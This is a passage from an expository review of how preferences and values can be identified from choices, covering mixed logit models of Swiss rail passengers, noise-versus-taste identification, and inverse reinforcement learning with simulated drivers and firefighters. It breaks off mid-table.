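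The table compares the two-type model with two of Apollo's mixed logits for the same data. The simpler mixed logit assumes that people's coefficients are independent of each other, and the other allows them to be correlated. Fit is measured by the log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. Random guessing would score −2,420.

| Model | Value of an hour | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
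| Two types | 16 and 44 francs | −1,562 |
| Mixed logit, independent | median 23 francs, middle half of passengers 11 to 47 | −1,446 |
| Mixed logit, correlated | median 24 francs, middle half of passengers 13 to 46 | −1,407 |

Passengers appear to differ a great deal in all three models. A few have very high values, which raises the averages above the medians, to about 40 francs in the independent model and 37 in the correlated one. The figures in francs are also dated. *SP survey 2025 on mode, route and departure time choices* (Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a new Swiss survey that point to a higher value of travel time than earlier surveys found.

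With mixed logit, working in francs can change the results, because researchers choose a distribution for the value of time instead of the time coefficient. Hess shows that if the time and fare coefficients are independent, people who are more sensitive to money must tend to have a lower value of time. If the value of time is independent of the fare coefficient, people who are more sensitive to money must also be more sensitive to time. In the Swiss model that allows correlation, people who are more sensitive to money are more sensitive to time and also have a lower value of time, so neither independence assumption holds.

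In 2012, Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved that choice data can identify the distribution of coefficients in a mixed logit without an assumed shape, under certain conditions, including enough variation in the options. Suppose two groups choose between connections at the same fare. Everyone in the first group has a coefficient of −0.05 per minute. In the second, half the people do not mind how long the journey takes and half have a coefficient of about −0.16. If one connection is 20 minutes faster, 73 per cent of each group pick it. If it is 60 minutes faster, 95 per cent of the first group pick it but only 75 per cent of the second, because the indifferent half still choose at random. Varying the time saved therefore distinguishes groups that look the same on one card.

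The theorem applies to the distribution of the coefficients, which are tastes divided by noise, so it does not separate tastes from noise. It also assumes unlimited data. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2018) proves that some features of the distribution are hard to estimate even if they are identified. These include its median and the share of people whose coefficient is below a given level. Normally, quadrupling the data halves an estimate's error, but here no well-behaved estimator improves that fast, and results can be unstable. Assuming a lognormal distribution makes estimates like those in the table much more stable, but they then depend on that assumption.

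### Can models separate noise from tastes?

Some people probably answer surveys more carefully than others. In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a way to study such differences, based on the fact that two groups with the same tastes but different noise have proportional coefficients. If A and B were two groups of passengers, B's coefficients would be exactly twice A's, and the researcher would conclude that A was twice as noisy. The coefficients of the two Swiss types are not proportional, since their ratios range from 1.6 to 15.5. Axhausen and colleagues made a similar assumption when they combined six experiments on trains, buses and cars, using the same tastes throughout and allowing the noise to differ between experiments.

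We would expect proportional coefficients if the two groups differed only in noise, but also if one group cared twice as much about everything. Swait and Louviere's method attributes the difference to noise because it assumes that both groups have the same tastes.

A later model tries to measure differences in noise between individuals. Fiebig and colleagues published this generalised multinomial logit, or G-MNL, in 2010. It gives each person coefficients of the form

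β = αμ + γη + (1 − γ)αη.

Here μ is the average taste, η is the person's departure from it, and α is the inverse of the person's noise scale. γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that departure is unaffected by noise. Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, reports that an early version of the work recovered the model from simulated data, and that the model fitted several real datasets better than a standard mixed logit.

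Feit explains that if people differ in α, all of a person's coefficients grow or shrink together, which makes them correlated across people and skews their distribution. The model uses this pattern to identify noise. With only one attribute, the pattern would not exist, and differences in noise would look like differences in taste. Feit applied a version of the model to choices between personal computers. Older people's choices appeared noisier, and those of self-described experts appeared less noisy. But experts might simply care more about computers, which would raise their coefficients in the same way. The model rules this out by assuming that noise and tastes are uncorrelated across people.

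Hess and Rose argue that no model of this type separates noise from tastes. People's tastes may be correlated for reasons unrelated to noise, and a mixed logit with correlated coefficients already allows for both explanations. In their view, G-MNL fits better only because multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution.

Hess and Rose test this on 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost, made by 2,197 people in a Danish survey. With normally distributed coefficients, adding a random noise scale improves the log-likelihood by 307, which earlier researchers would have taken as strong evidence that some people choose more noisily than others. But a normal variable multiplied by a lognormal one is no longer normal, so the new model can also fit distribution shapes that the old one could not. Hess and Rose then make the coefficients lognormal too.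 The product of two lognormals is another lognormal, so the extra flexibility disappears.

| Lognormal model | Number of parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tastes, same noise for everyone | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Independent tastes, noise varies | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Correlated tastes, same noise for everyone | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Correlated tastes, noise varies | 6 | −9,323.9 |

The models in the second and third rows describe the same distribution of coefficients, even though people differ enormously in how randomly they choose in the second model and not at all in the third. The tiny difference in fit comes from the simulations used to estimate the models. The last model has one parameter too many, so many combinations of its parameters fit equally well.

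A random noise scale can therefore be recovered from choices only if the researcher already knows something about the tastes, such as that they are independent of each other. Fiebig and colleagues concede that G-MNL can be seen as a more flexible distribution. Hess and Rose consider this the only correct interpretation, though they do not deny that people differ in noise. In the correlated model of the Swiss data, the logarithms of the time and fare coefficients have a correlation of 0.89. This may be because people who care about money also care about time, or because some people answered more carefully, and the data don't show which.

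Hess and Rose recommend using other information, such as features of the survey that should affect noise or separate measures of how engaged people were. For example, researchers could give passengers less time for some of the cards. If the passengers' coefficients all fell by half on those cards, a natural explanation would be that the noise had doubled. This would measure how each person's noise changed, but comparing A's noise with B's would still require a common standard.

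### When noise depends on the options

The logit model also assumes that noise is the same on every card. This implies that a ten-minute saving affects choices equally on a half-hour trip and a five-hour one. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2006), in *Discrete choice models with multiplicative error terms*, suggest that passengers may instead compare connections in relative terms. Their model multiplies each score by a random number instead of adding one. If G is the total burden of a connection, measured in francs, then

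P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + (G₁/G₂)^λ).

Doubling both burdens does not change the probability, so a person who finds everything about travel twice as unpleasant makes the same choices. A personal scale factor therefore cancels, and no assumption is needed about how it varies between people. The number λ, which determines how sharply people respond to relative differences, is assumed to be the same for everyone.

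Fosgerau and Bierlaire fitted both the additive and the multiplicative model to the Swiss rail choices. When they assumed everyone had the same tastes, the additive model fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −1,668 against −1,676. When they let the value of time vary between people, the multiplicative model fitted better, at −1,569 against −1,595. On Danish train choices, a multiplicative model with no differences in taste fitted better than an additive model that included them. Part of what looks like a difference in taste may therefore come from a wrong assumption about noise.

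Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose that noise depends on how difficult a trade-off is. They measure how easy a comparison is by the ratio

|V₁ − V₂| / Σ |wₖ(x₁ₖ − x₂ₖ)|,

where x₁ₖ and x₂ₖ are the two options' levels of attribute k. The numerator is the overall difference between the options. The denominator adds up the differences on each attribute, ignoring which option they favour. If one option is better on everything, the ratio is 1. If large advantages nearly cancel large disadvantages, it is close to 0.

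One of their examples uses phone plans for someone who needs 12 gigabytes a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11 | $3.35 | $51.20 |
| X′ | $32 | $1.60 | $51.20 |
| Y | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 |

X and X′ both save $12.70 compared with Y. Choosing between X and Y is easy because X costs only 50 cents more in fees and saves $13.20 on data. The net saving divided by the sum of these two differences is 12.70 / 13.70 = 0.93. X′ costs $21.50 more in fees and saves $34.20 on data, so its ratio is 12.70 / 55.70 = 0.23. A logit model with constant noise predicts the same rate of mistakes in both comparisons.

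Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on 662 choices between options with several attributes. Because the experimenters told participants what each attribute was worth, the experimenters knew which option was better and could measure mistakes without estimating tastes. People chose the worse option about 5 per cent of the time when the ratio was highest and more than 30 per cent of the time when it was lowest. They also contradicted their own answers less than 5 per cent of the time on the easiest choices and more than 20 per cent on the hardest. Shubatt and Yang's model predicted choices about as well as leading alternatives, with fewer parameters.

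For passenger A, saving 10 minutes for 3 francs and saving 60 minutes for 28 francs are both worth a net 2 francs, so the logit model gives the faster connection a 55 per cent chance in both cases. Shubatt and Yang's account instead uses the ratio of the net gain to the sum of the time's value and the extra fare. This ratio is 2/8 = 0.25 in the first case and 2/58 = 0.03 in the second, so A's choice in the second case should be close to 50-50. A survey with many large trade-offs would then make passengers' choices look more random than a survey with small ones, even if their tastes were the same. The price at which A is equally likely to choose either connection would not change, but a researcher who fitted the wrong noise model could still misestimate it by giving some survey cards too much weight.

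Doubling all of a person's tastes leaves this ratio unchanged too, so in both Shubatt and Yang's model and Fosgerau and Bierlaire's, caring twice as much about everything would not make B more consistent than A. If B chose more consistently, B would have to be better at comparing options. But this conclusion follows from how the models define noise, and the passengers' choices cannot confirm it.

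### What pairs cannot show

The Swiss passengers always compared two connections. Suppose a researcher had unlimited answers about pairs among three connections, of which two are slow and one is fast, and every pair split passengers evenly. The same people might disagree with each other about all three connections independently. Or they might consider the slow connections almost identical, so that half of them prefer both slow ones to the fast one and the other half prefer the reverse. The two explanations differ only when passengers choose from all three:

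| | Slow 1 | Slow 2 | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent opinions | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Slow connections almost identical | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A railway that wants to add a second slow train needs to know which is right. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is general, assuming that the options' scores follow a joint normal distribution across people. For any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce exactly the same results on every pair. If people pick the best of three instead, their choices determine both the averages and the correlations. The scores' common unit and starting point remain undetermined, so these choices don't reveal the noise scale either.

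The theorem treats each answer separately. If the researcher knows which answers came from the same person and that person's scores stay the same, their answers to several pairs can provide the missing information, because together they show how the person ranks the options. The Swiss data link each passenger's nine answers. The attributes also help, because anyone who dislikes long journeys scores slow trains lower, so the model predicts a correlation between two slow trains' scores without a separate parameter for it.

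Choices between two options also cannot determine the average and spread of opinion about each option on a common scale, because scores and randomness can grow together without changing any of those choices (see the first section). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that also asking whether each option's score passes a low threshold, and whether it passes a high one, is enough to determine both the average and the spread.

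For example, passengers could say whether a connection is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose scores are normally distributed, "acceptable" means a score of at least 0, and "good" means a score of at least 1. If 84 per cent call a connection acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, its average is 1, because half the scores are above 1. Its standard deviation is also 1, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution is above the point one standard deviation below the average. If only 69 per cent call another connection acceptable and 50 per cent call it good, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two connections would tie in a direct comparison, but passengers disagree twice as much about the second.

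The same questions could help compare how noisy passengers A and B are. If B's answers about a connection vary half as much as A's, relative to the distance between "acceptable" and "good", B is less noisy on that scale. But both passengers must mean the same thing by the two words. If the gap between an acceptable and a good connection is twice as large for B as for A, B's answers will look less noisy even if B is just as noisy as A.

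## Simulated drivers and firefighters whose values are known

The Swiss rail passengers chose between two complete journeys, whereas a driver crossing a city makes a series of turns, each of which determines which roads are available next. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the driver's goals from such sequences. They often test these methods on simulated agents, because they set the agents' weights and can check whether the method finds them.

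The standard model has states, such as the road the driver is on, and actions, such as turning left. Each action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and earns a numerical reward. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, but a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ means a less patient agent. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from a policy. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inverse problem in 2000, argued that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does.

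### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does. Ng and colleagues proved a less trivial case in 1999. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for a final state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which behaviour is optimal. This method is called potential shaping, and Φ is called the potential.

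Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 can go from home to work through the city centre or on the ring road. Let Φ be −10 on the ring road and 0 at home and at work.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to ring road | −2 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −11 |
| Ring road to work | −2 | 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 | 8 |
| Home to work through the centre | −5 | 0 | −5 |

With the original rewards, the ring road totals −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8. With the shaped ones, it totals −11 + 0.9 × 8 = −3.8. The centre totals −5 either way, so the driver takes the ring road by the same margin of 1.2. Shaping subtracts 9 when the driver joins the ring road and adds 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the time of the decision. The original rewards describe a driver who finds the ring road mildly unpleasant throughout, while the shaped ones describe a driver who hates joining it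 and enjoys leaving it. If the rewards stood for comfort, these would be very different groundings.

### What different kinds of data determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an observer could learn from unlimited data of various kinds.

| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
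|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Every change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy behaviour | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trips | At least a common scale factor, and in some environments much more, as well as rewards for impossible steps |
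| Noisy comparisons of parts of trips | Only rewards for impossible steps |

A driver who always takes the ring road shows only that the centre is no better. The reward for the centre could be −4 or −400. Noisy behaviour is more informative. If the driver follows a logit model with a known noise scale of 1, and the reward for the ring road is 1.2 higher than for the centre, the driver takes the ring road 77 per cent of the time. An observer can calculate the difference in reward from that frequency.

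Redistribution arises when the reward depends on what happens after an action. Suppose the ring road is jammed on half of all days. A reward of −1 on clear days and −3 on jammed ones leads to the same behaviour as −2 on both, but the two would give different forecasts if jams became more common. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

Comparing single steps of a trip can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, which comparing complete trips from home cannot do because their totals are the same under both. For example, the observer could ask whether the driver would rather make the step from the ring road to work or make no trip. The driver picks the step 12 per cent of the time under its original reward of −2, and almost always under its shaped reward of 8.

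In the last two rows of the table, the noisy comparisons reveal more than the error-free ones because how often each answer is given depends on the size of the difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

The kinds of answer that are most useful can change when there is little data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer as ruling out some sets of weights and measures how large a region of possible weights is left. With five answers of each kind, demonstrations of good behaviour left the smallest region, because one demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited answers, comparisons left the smallest region, because they also rank options that a good driver would never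 take.

### Two drivers with different patience

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must sum to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts. That leaves n numbers free, one per state, which Cao and colleagues identify with the total reward v(s) that the agent expects to collect from state s onwards, including a term for noise. For any choice of v, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π:

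f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that may follow).

Here λ is the noise scale, which the observer is assumed to know. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives an agent who looks no further than the next step. In the ring road example, the rewards would then be log 0.77 = −0.26 for joining the ring road, log 0.23 = −1.46 for the centre and 0 for the step from the ring road to work. The observer cannot tell from the policy whether an action is attractive in itself or because of where it leads.

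A second driver with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 can help to separate these.

| Description | Takes the ring road at γ = 0.9 | Takes the ring road at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 77% | 88% |
| Shaped rewards | 77% | 12% |
| Next step only | 77% | 77% |

If the second driver takes the ring road 88 per cent of the time, the observer has two equations. Let r₁ be the reward for joining the ring road, r₂ for the step from there to work and r₃ for the centre. The frequencies imply margins of r₁ + 0.9r₂ − r₃ = 1.2 and r₁ + 0.5r₂ − r₃ = 2. Subtracting gives r₂ = −2, and substituting that back gives r₁ − r₃ = 3.

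The separate sizes of r₁ and r₃ remain unknown. The drivers leave home once and never return, so adding a bonus to everything they do at home would not change any choice. Cao and colleagues prove that choices made under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions lead to different places, determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of problems meets a certain condition. The example would meet it if drivers could travel from each of the three places to either of the others.

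The two situations must also differ enough for the estimate to be stable. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.85, the correct frequency would be 79 per cent. An observer who measured it as 77 per cent would conclude that r₂ is 0 instead of −2.

An observer can also remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention that picks one reward from those that fit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such conventions. Economists often set the reward of one action in each state to zero. In machine learning, Ng and Russell originally chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions of sparsity and low rank, which favour simple rewards. If the observer sets r₂ and r₃ to zero, r₁ becomes 1.2, which is correct for the patient driver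 but wrong for the impatient one.

Using more environments does not require such a choice. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their algorithm therefore picks environments that rule out different sets of weights before asking questions within them. In their experiments, the learned rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards learned by spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that learning from sufficiently different environments guarantees a reward that works in new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

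### When the observer has the wrong model

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if that assumption is slightly wrong. The two standard models of noisy behaviour tolerate a wrong noise scale, which only multiplies all the rewards by a common factor. They tolerate no other error if the observer wants the correct ranking of all policies, but if the observer wants only the best policy, one of them requires just that the agent takes the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

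Even a small error in the discount factor can lead to badly wrong predictions. In the ring road example, a potential of −1,000 fits the behaviour at γ = 0.9 as well as a potential of −10 does. But with −1,000, the ring road totals about −13.8 at γ = 0.89 instead of −3.8, so the observer would expect the driver to go through the centre. Skalse and Abate prove that, in all but trivial environments, a reward learned from behaviour at one discount factor can be as wrong as possible at another, however close the two are.

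Skalse and Abate also show that two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. But their proof uses agents whose rewards are so small that they behave almost at random, whether they slightly like or slightly dislike an outcome. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding rewards that small.

Real people probably do not discount in the standard way either. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human choices better than standard discounting. Buying a gym membership earns −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home earns 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

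An observer who assumes standard discounting can explain this only by concluding that buying a membership is not unpleasant in itself. The paper proves that for discounting of this kind, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward to find the person's best policy. (People may also have biases that the observer knows nothing about, which is a harder problem.)

Many of these difficulties come from allowing any reward at all. An observer who already knows how each road scores on each value has to find only a few weights. This would rule out the shaped rewards in the example if the driver's only values were saving time and saving fuel. Spending time or fuel could then never raise the reward, so no non-negative weights could turn the last step into a gain of 8.

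### First the values, then the weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this idea in a method with two stages. The first stage learns a reward for each value from ratings that concern only that value. An expert compares two trips, τ and τ′, and gives a number y between 0 and 1. When the value is comfort, y is 0.5 if the trips are equally comfortable and approaches 1 if τ is much more comfortable. The method assumes that y follows the Bradley–Terry formula for the trips' true comfort scores, A(τ) and A(τ′), although y is a graded judgement here and not the frequency of a noisy choice. A single rating therefore gives the difference between the two scores, log(y / (1 − y)) = A(τ) − A(τ′). A rating of 0.73 means that τ scores about 1 higher than τ′. If τ′ is then rated 0.62 against a third trip, it scores about 0.5 higher than that trip, so τ scores about 1.5 higher than the third trip even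 though the expert never compared them.

A neural network learns a reward for each step so that the totals for whole trips match these ratings. Proposition 1 in the paper states that if the network reproduces every rating and a chain of comparisons connects all the trips, the learned totals equal the true ones plus a constant. This follows from the formula because equal ratings imply equal differences between the totals of compared trips, so the gap between the learned and true totals is the same for every trip in the chain.

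A learned grounding is as good as the true one if it differs only by a constant for each value and one positive scale factor b shared by all values (Proposition 2 in the first section). Each trip's weighted total is then b times its total under the true grounding, plus a number that is the same for every trip, so the ranking of trips cannot change.

The proof fails if each value has its own b. Suppose one trip scores 1 higher than another on comfort and 1.5 lower on efficiency, and both weights are 1, so its total is 0.5 lower. If the learned comfort scores are twice as large as they should be, its total becomes 0.5 higher. The second stage could still reproduce the driver's behaviour by halving the comfort weight, as with the earlier change of units.

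The common factor comes from using the same formula for all the values. One unit of comfort or efficiency is defined as a lead that earns a rating of 0.73. In the simulations, a computer calculates the ratings from the true scores, so the units match. For human experts, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating y from ratings on a scale such as 1 to 10. But experts might use the whole scale for comfort and only the middle for efficiency, which would stretch comfort relative to efficiency.

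Fixed output ranges also help. The firefighter network can only produce rewards between −1 and 1, the same range as the true rewards, and the route network keeps the scores for different values at similar sizes. Both depend on the designers knowing a suitable range.

The second stage learns the weights from behaviour. It starts with a guess, works out how an agent with those weights would act, and compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state. The algorithm lowers the comfort weight if the simulated agent scores higher on comfort than the observed one, and raises it if the simulated agent scores lower. It repeats this until the two agents behave alike. Potential shaping left over from the first stage doesn't change how the simulated agent behaves under any given weights. If each value's reward is shaped by its own potential, the weighted sum of the rewards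 is shaped by the weighted sum of the potentials, which leaves behaviour unchanged.

### Firefighters who choose between caution and rescue

The first simulation puts a firefighter in a burning high-rise, with 1,200 possible states and 50 decisions in a run. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible. When the firefighter knows little about the building, finding out more scores 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Evacuating people scores 1.0 for proximity, but its score for professionalism falls as the fire intensifies.

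Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained the first stage on 10,000 rated pairs of action sequences for each value. To test the learned scores, they combined them with six sets of weights and ranked random pairs of sequences. The rankings matched those from the true scores in more than 98 per cent of cases. The second stage then recovered all six sets of weights to within about 0.002. For example, it learned weights of 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 on professionalism and 0.8 on proximity.

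Two features of the simulation make this easier. The values often conflict, so different weights lead to different behaviour. As the weight on professionalism rises from 0 to 1, the average professionalism score rises from about 4.2 to 4.9 and the proximity score falls from 3.5 to 2.9. The firefighters also act with some randomness, in exactly the form the algorithm assumes, so how often they take each action helps indicate how large the weights are.

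The algorithm also used the exact action frequencies implied by each firefighter's policy, whereas an observer of real firefighters would have only a sample of their actions. The result is therefore close to a test of identification with unlimited data.

### Drivers in Shanghai

The second simulation uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments. Sustainability and efficiency are again measured by fuel and time, and the third value is comfort, which is lower on fast roads. The first stage ranked all the test pairs correctly. The second stage reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties, but often with the wrong weights.

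The table shows three drivers who each put a third of their weight on comfort and divide the rest differently. The weights and average scores are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores of the true driver's trips | Random route pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 95.0% |
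| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | −6.77, −9.06, −4.81 | 97.8% |

The first driver does not care about sustainability at all and the third does not care about efficiency, yet their trips score almost the same on all three values. Someone reading the learned weights would wrongly conclude that the first driver cares somewhat about sustainability. The algorithm does not correct this error, because it stops changing the weights once the routes match. The weights it reports may therefore depend on its starting weights. That could be why the learned weights were so accurate for the driver with equal weights, who is in the middle of the range.

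Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues blame the correlation between values, because roads that save time tend to save fuel too. Their figures for each road type only partly support this. A primary road takes much less time and fuel per kilometre than a residential street, but a secondary road takes even less fuel than a primary one and much more time. Across the six road types, the correlation between fuel and time per kilometre is only about 0.3. Road length probably matters more, because the simulation multiplies every figure by it, which makes a detour worse for all three values at once.

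The drivers are also harder to tell apart because, unlike the firefighters, they always take the best route. Their behaviour therefore shows only that no other route has a higher total, and a small change in the weights usually leaves the best route the same. If the drivers sometimes took the second-best route, how often they took each route would distinguish the first driver from the third, unless time and fuel rose and fell exactly together.

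More observations of the same drivers would not help, since they would only repeat the same routes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for noisy agents: if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trips. But they measure the error by how much it worsens the fit, so an error that leaves the fit unchanged, such as moving weight from efficiency to sustainability when the two always change together, need not shrink.

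The last column of the table shows that the learned weights for the first driver misjudge 5 per cent of random route pairs, although some of these may be near-ties, which the researchers counted separately. Asking the driver to compare two routes they would never take could therefore reveal the mistake without adding new roads.

### A road that saves time but burns fuel

Another solution is to add a route on which the values have different scores. Suppose a town has three routes, and sustainability and efficiency have the same score as each other on each route. The true weights are (0, 1, 2), in the same order as before.

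| Route | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency | Total with weights (0, 1, 2) | Total with weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | −3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| Main road | −2 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Motorway | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| New hill road | −2 | −2.5 | −0.75 | −4 | −5.25 |

Before the hill road opens, the two sets of weights give the same totals. Suppose the driver chooses between two routes at a time, and the choices are slightly noisy, with a known noise scale of 1. The driver takes the main road over the back streets 73 per cent of the time, so its total is higher by 1, and the motorway over the main road 62 per cent of the time, so its total is higher by 0.5. If S is the sum of the weights on sustainability and efficiency and c is the weight on comfort, then S − c = 1 and S − 1.5c = 0.5. This gives c = 1 and S = 2, but the choices don't determine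 how S is split between sustainability and efficiency.

The hill road is as uncomfortable as the motorway and a little faster, but it burns more fuel. Its lead over the motorway is a quarter of the efficiency weight minus the full sustainability weight. If the driver takes the hill road 62 per cent of the time, the lead is 0.5, which together with S = 2 gives a weight of 0 on sustainability and 2 on efficiency. A driver with weights (1, 1, 1) would take the hill road only 32 per cent of the time.

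A driver who never makes mistakes would reveal less. They would always take the hill road, which would show only that sustainability has at most a quarter of the weight of efficiency. If S is still 2, sustainability's weight is between 0 and 0.4. Narrowing this range would require more routes that trade fuel for time at different rates.

A researcher usually can't build a road, but other changes have a similar effect. A driver who switches to an electric car faces new fuel costs on the same roads, and one who moves to a hillier city faces new combinations of time and fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tried their method on sequences of decisions by real people. Before collecting such data, researchers could take the roads they plan to use and simulate drivers with very different weights. If the simulated drivers take the same routes, researchers won't be able to infer real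 drivers' weights from their routes either.

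## The same train passengers when the meaning of comfort is learned too

The simulated drivers had exact comfort scores, so a computer could rate their routes correctly. The Swiss rail survey lists each connection's travel time, fare, headway and interchanges but has no comfort score, so someone still has to say how these add up to comfort. In their 2025 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used the passengers' choices to learn simultaneously what comfort means and how much weight it has.

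### Learning scores and weights together

The method assumes that passengers care about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. For each pair of connections in the survey, the researchers stated which was better on each value. The faster connection is more time-efficient and the cheaper one more cost-efficient. A connection is more comfortable if it has both a shorter headway and fewer interchanges. In 28 per cent of the pairs, neither connection was better on both, so the researchers left the comfort comparison open.

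A separate neural network for each value then learns to score connections. Each network takes all four attributes as input, so the comfort network also receives travel time and fare, and only the comfort comparisons limit how it uses them. All passengers share the same groundings, but the weights can differ between groups.

The method considers only groundings that reproduce as many of the value comparisons as possible. Among these, it looks for the groundings and weights that best fit the passengers' choices. During training, the algorithm penalises errors on the value comparisons, and it raises the penalty for a value whenever that value's network does worse than its best result so far.

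It might seem safer to finish the groundings before looking at the choices. The researchers use a small counterexample to show why this can fail, which we can restate with three trains:

| Connection | Comfort and cost scores, grounding 1 | Comfort and cost scores, grounding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable but expensive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cheap but uncomfortable | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| In between | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

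Both groundings rank the trains in the same order on comfort and in the same order on cost. Suppose a passenger likes the comfortable train best, then the cheap one, then the one in between. Under grounding 1, weights of 0.6 on comfort and 0.4 on cost give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the passenger's order. Under grounding 2, no weights produce that order, because ranking the comfortable train above the cheap one requires a comfort weight above 0.5, and any such weight also ranks the train in between above the cheap one. A method that had already settled on grounding 2 could not represent this passenger's preferences.

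Learning everything together avoids this problem, but the passengers' overall choices then also influence what "comfort" and "cost" mean. In the example, the passenger's ranking favours a cost score of 0.3 over 0.7 for the train in between, although no cost comparison supports either number.

### All the weight on comfort

The researchers first put all 388 passengers in one group. Over ten runs, the average weights were 0 on time, 0 on cost and 0.99 on comfort. The model reproduced 80.7 per cent of the passengers' choices and all the value comparisons.

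Taken literally, the weights imply that Swiss passengers don't care how long a journey takes or what it costs, whereas the logit models of the same data indicate that they would pay to save time. The researchers suggest that the weights came out this way because the model could assign any comfort score in 28 per cent of the pairs.

To see how this could happen, suppose a passenger doesn't care about comfort and puts a weight of 1/3 on each minute saved and 2/3 on each franc saved. The last column shows connection 1's lead in total score.

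| Pair | Connection 1 compared with connection 2 | More comfortable, by the researchers' rule | Lead of connection 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min faster, 4 francs dearer, shorter headway, fewer interchanges | Connection 1 | (20 − 8) / 3 = 4 |
| B | 20 min faster, 4 francs dearer, shorter headway, more interchanges | Left open | (20 − 8) / 3 = 4 |
| C | 10 min slower, 8 francs cheaper, longer headway, fewer interchanges | Left open | (−10 + 16) / 3 = 2 |
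| D | 10 min faster, 8 francs dearer, longer headway, fewer interchanges | Left open | (10 − 16) / 3 = −2 |

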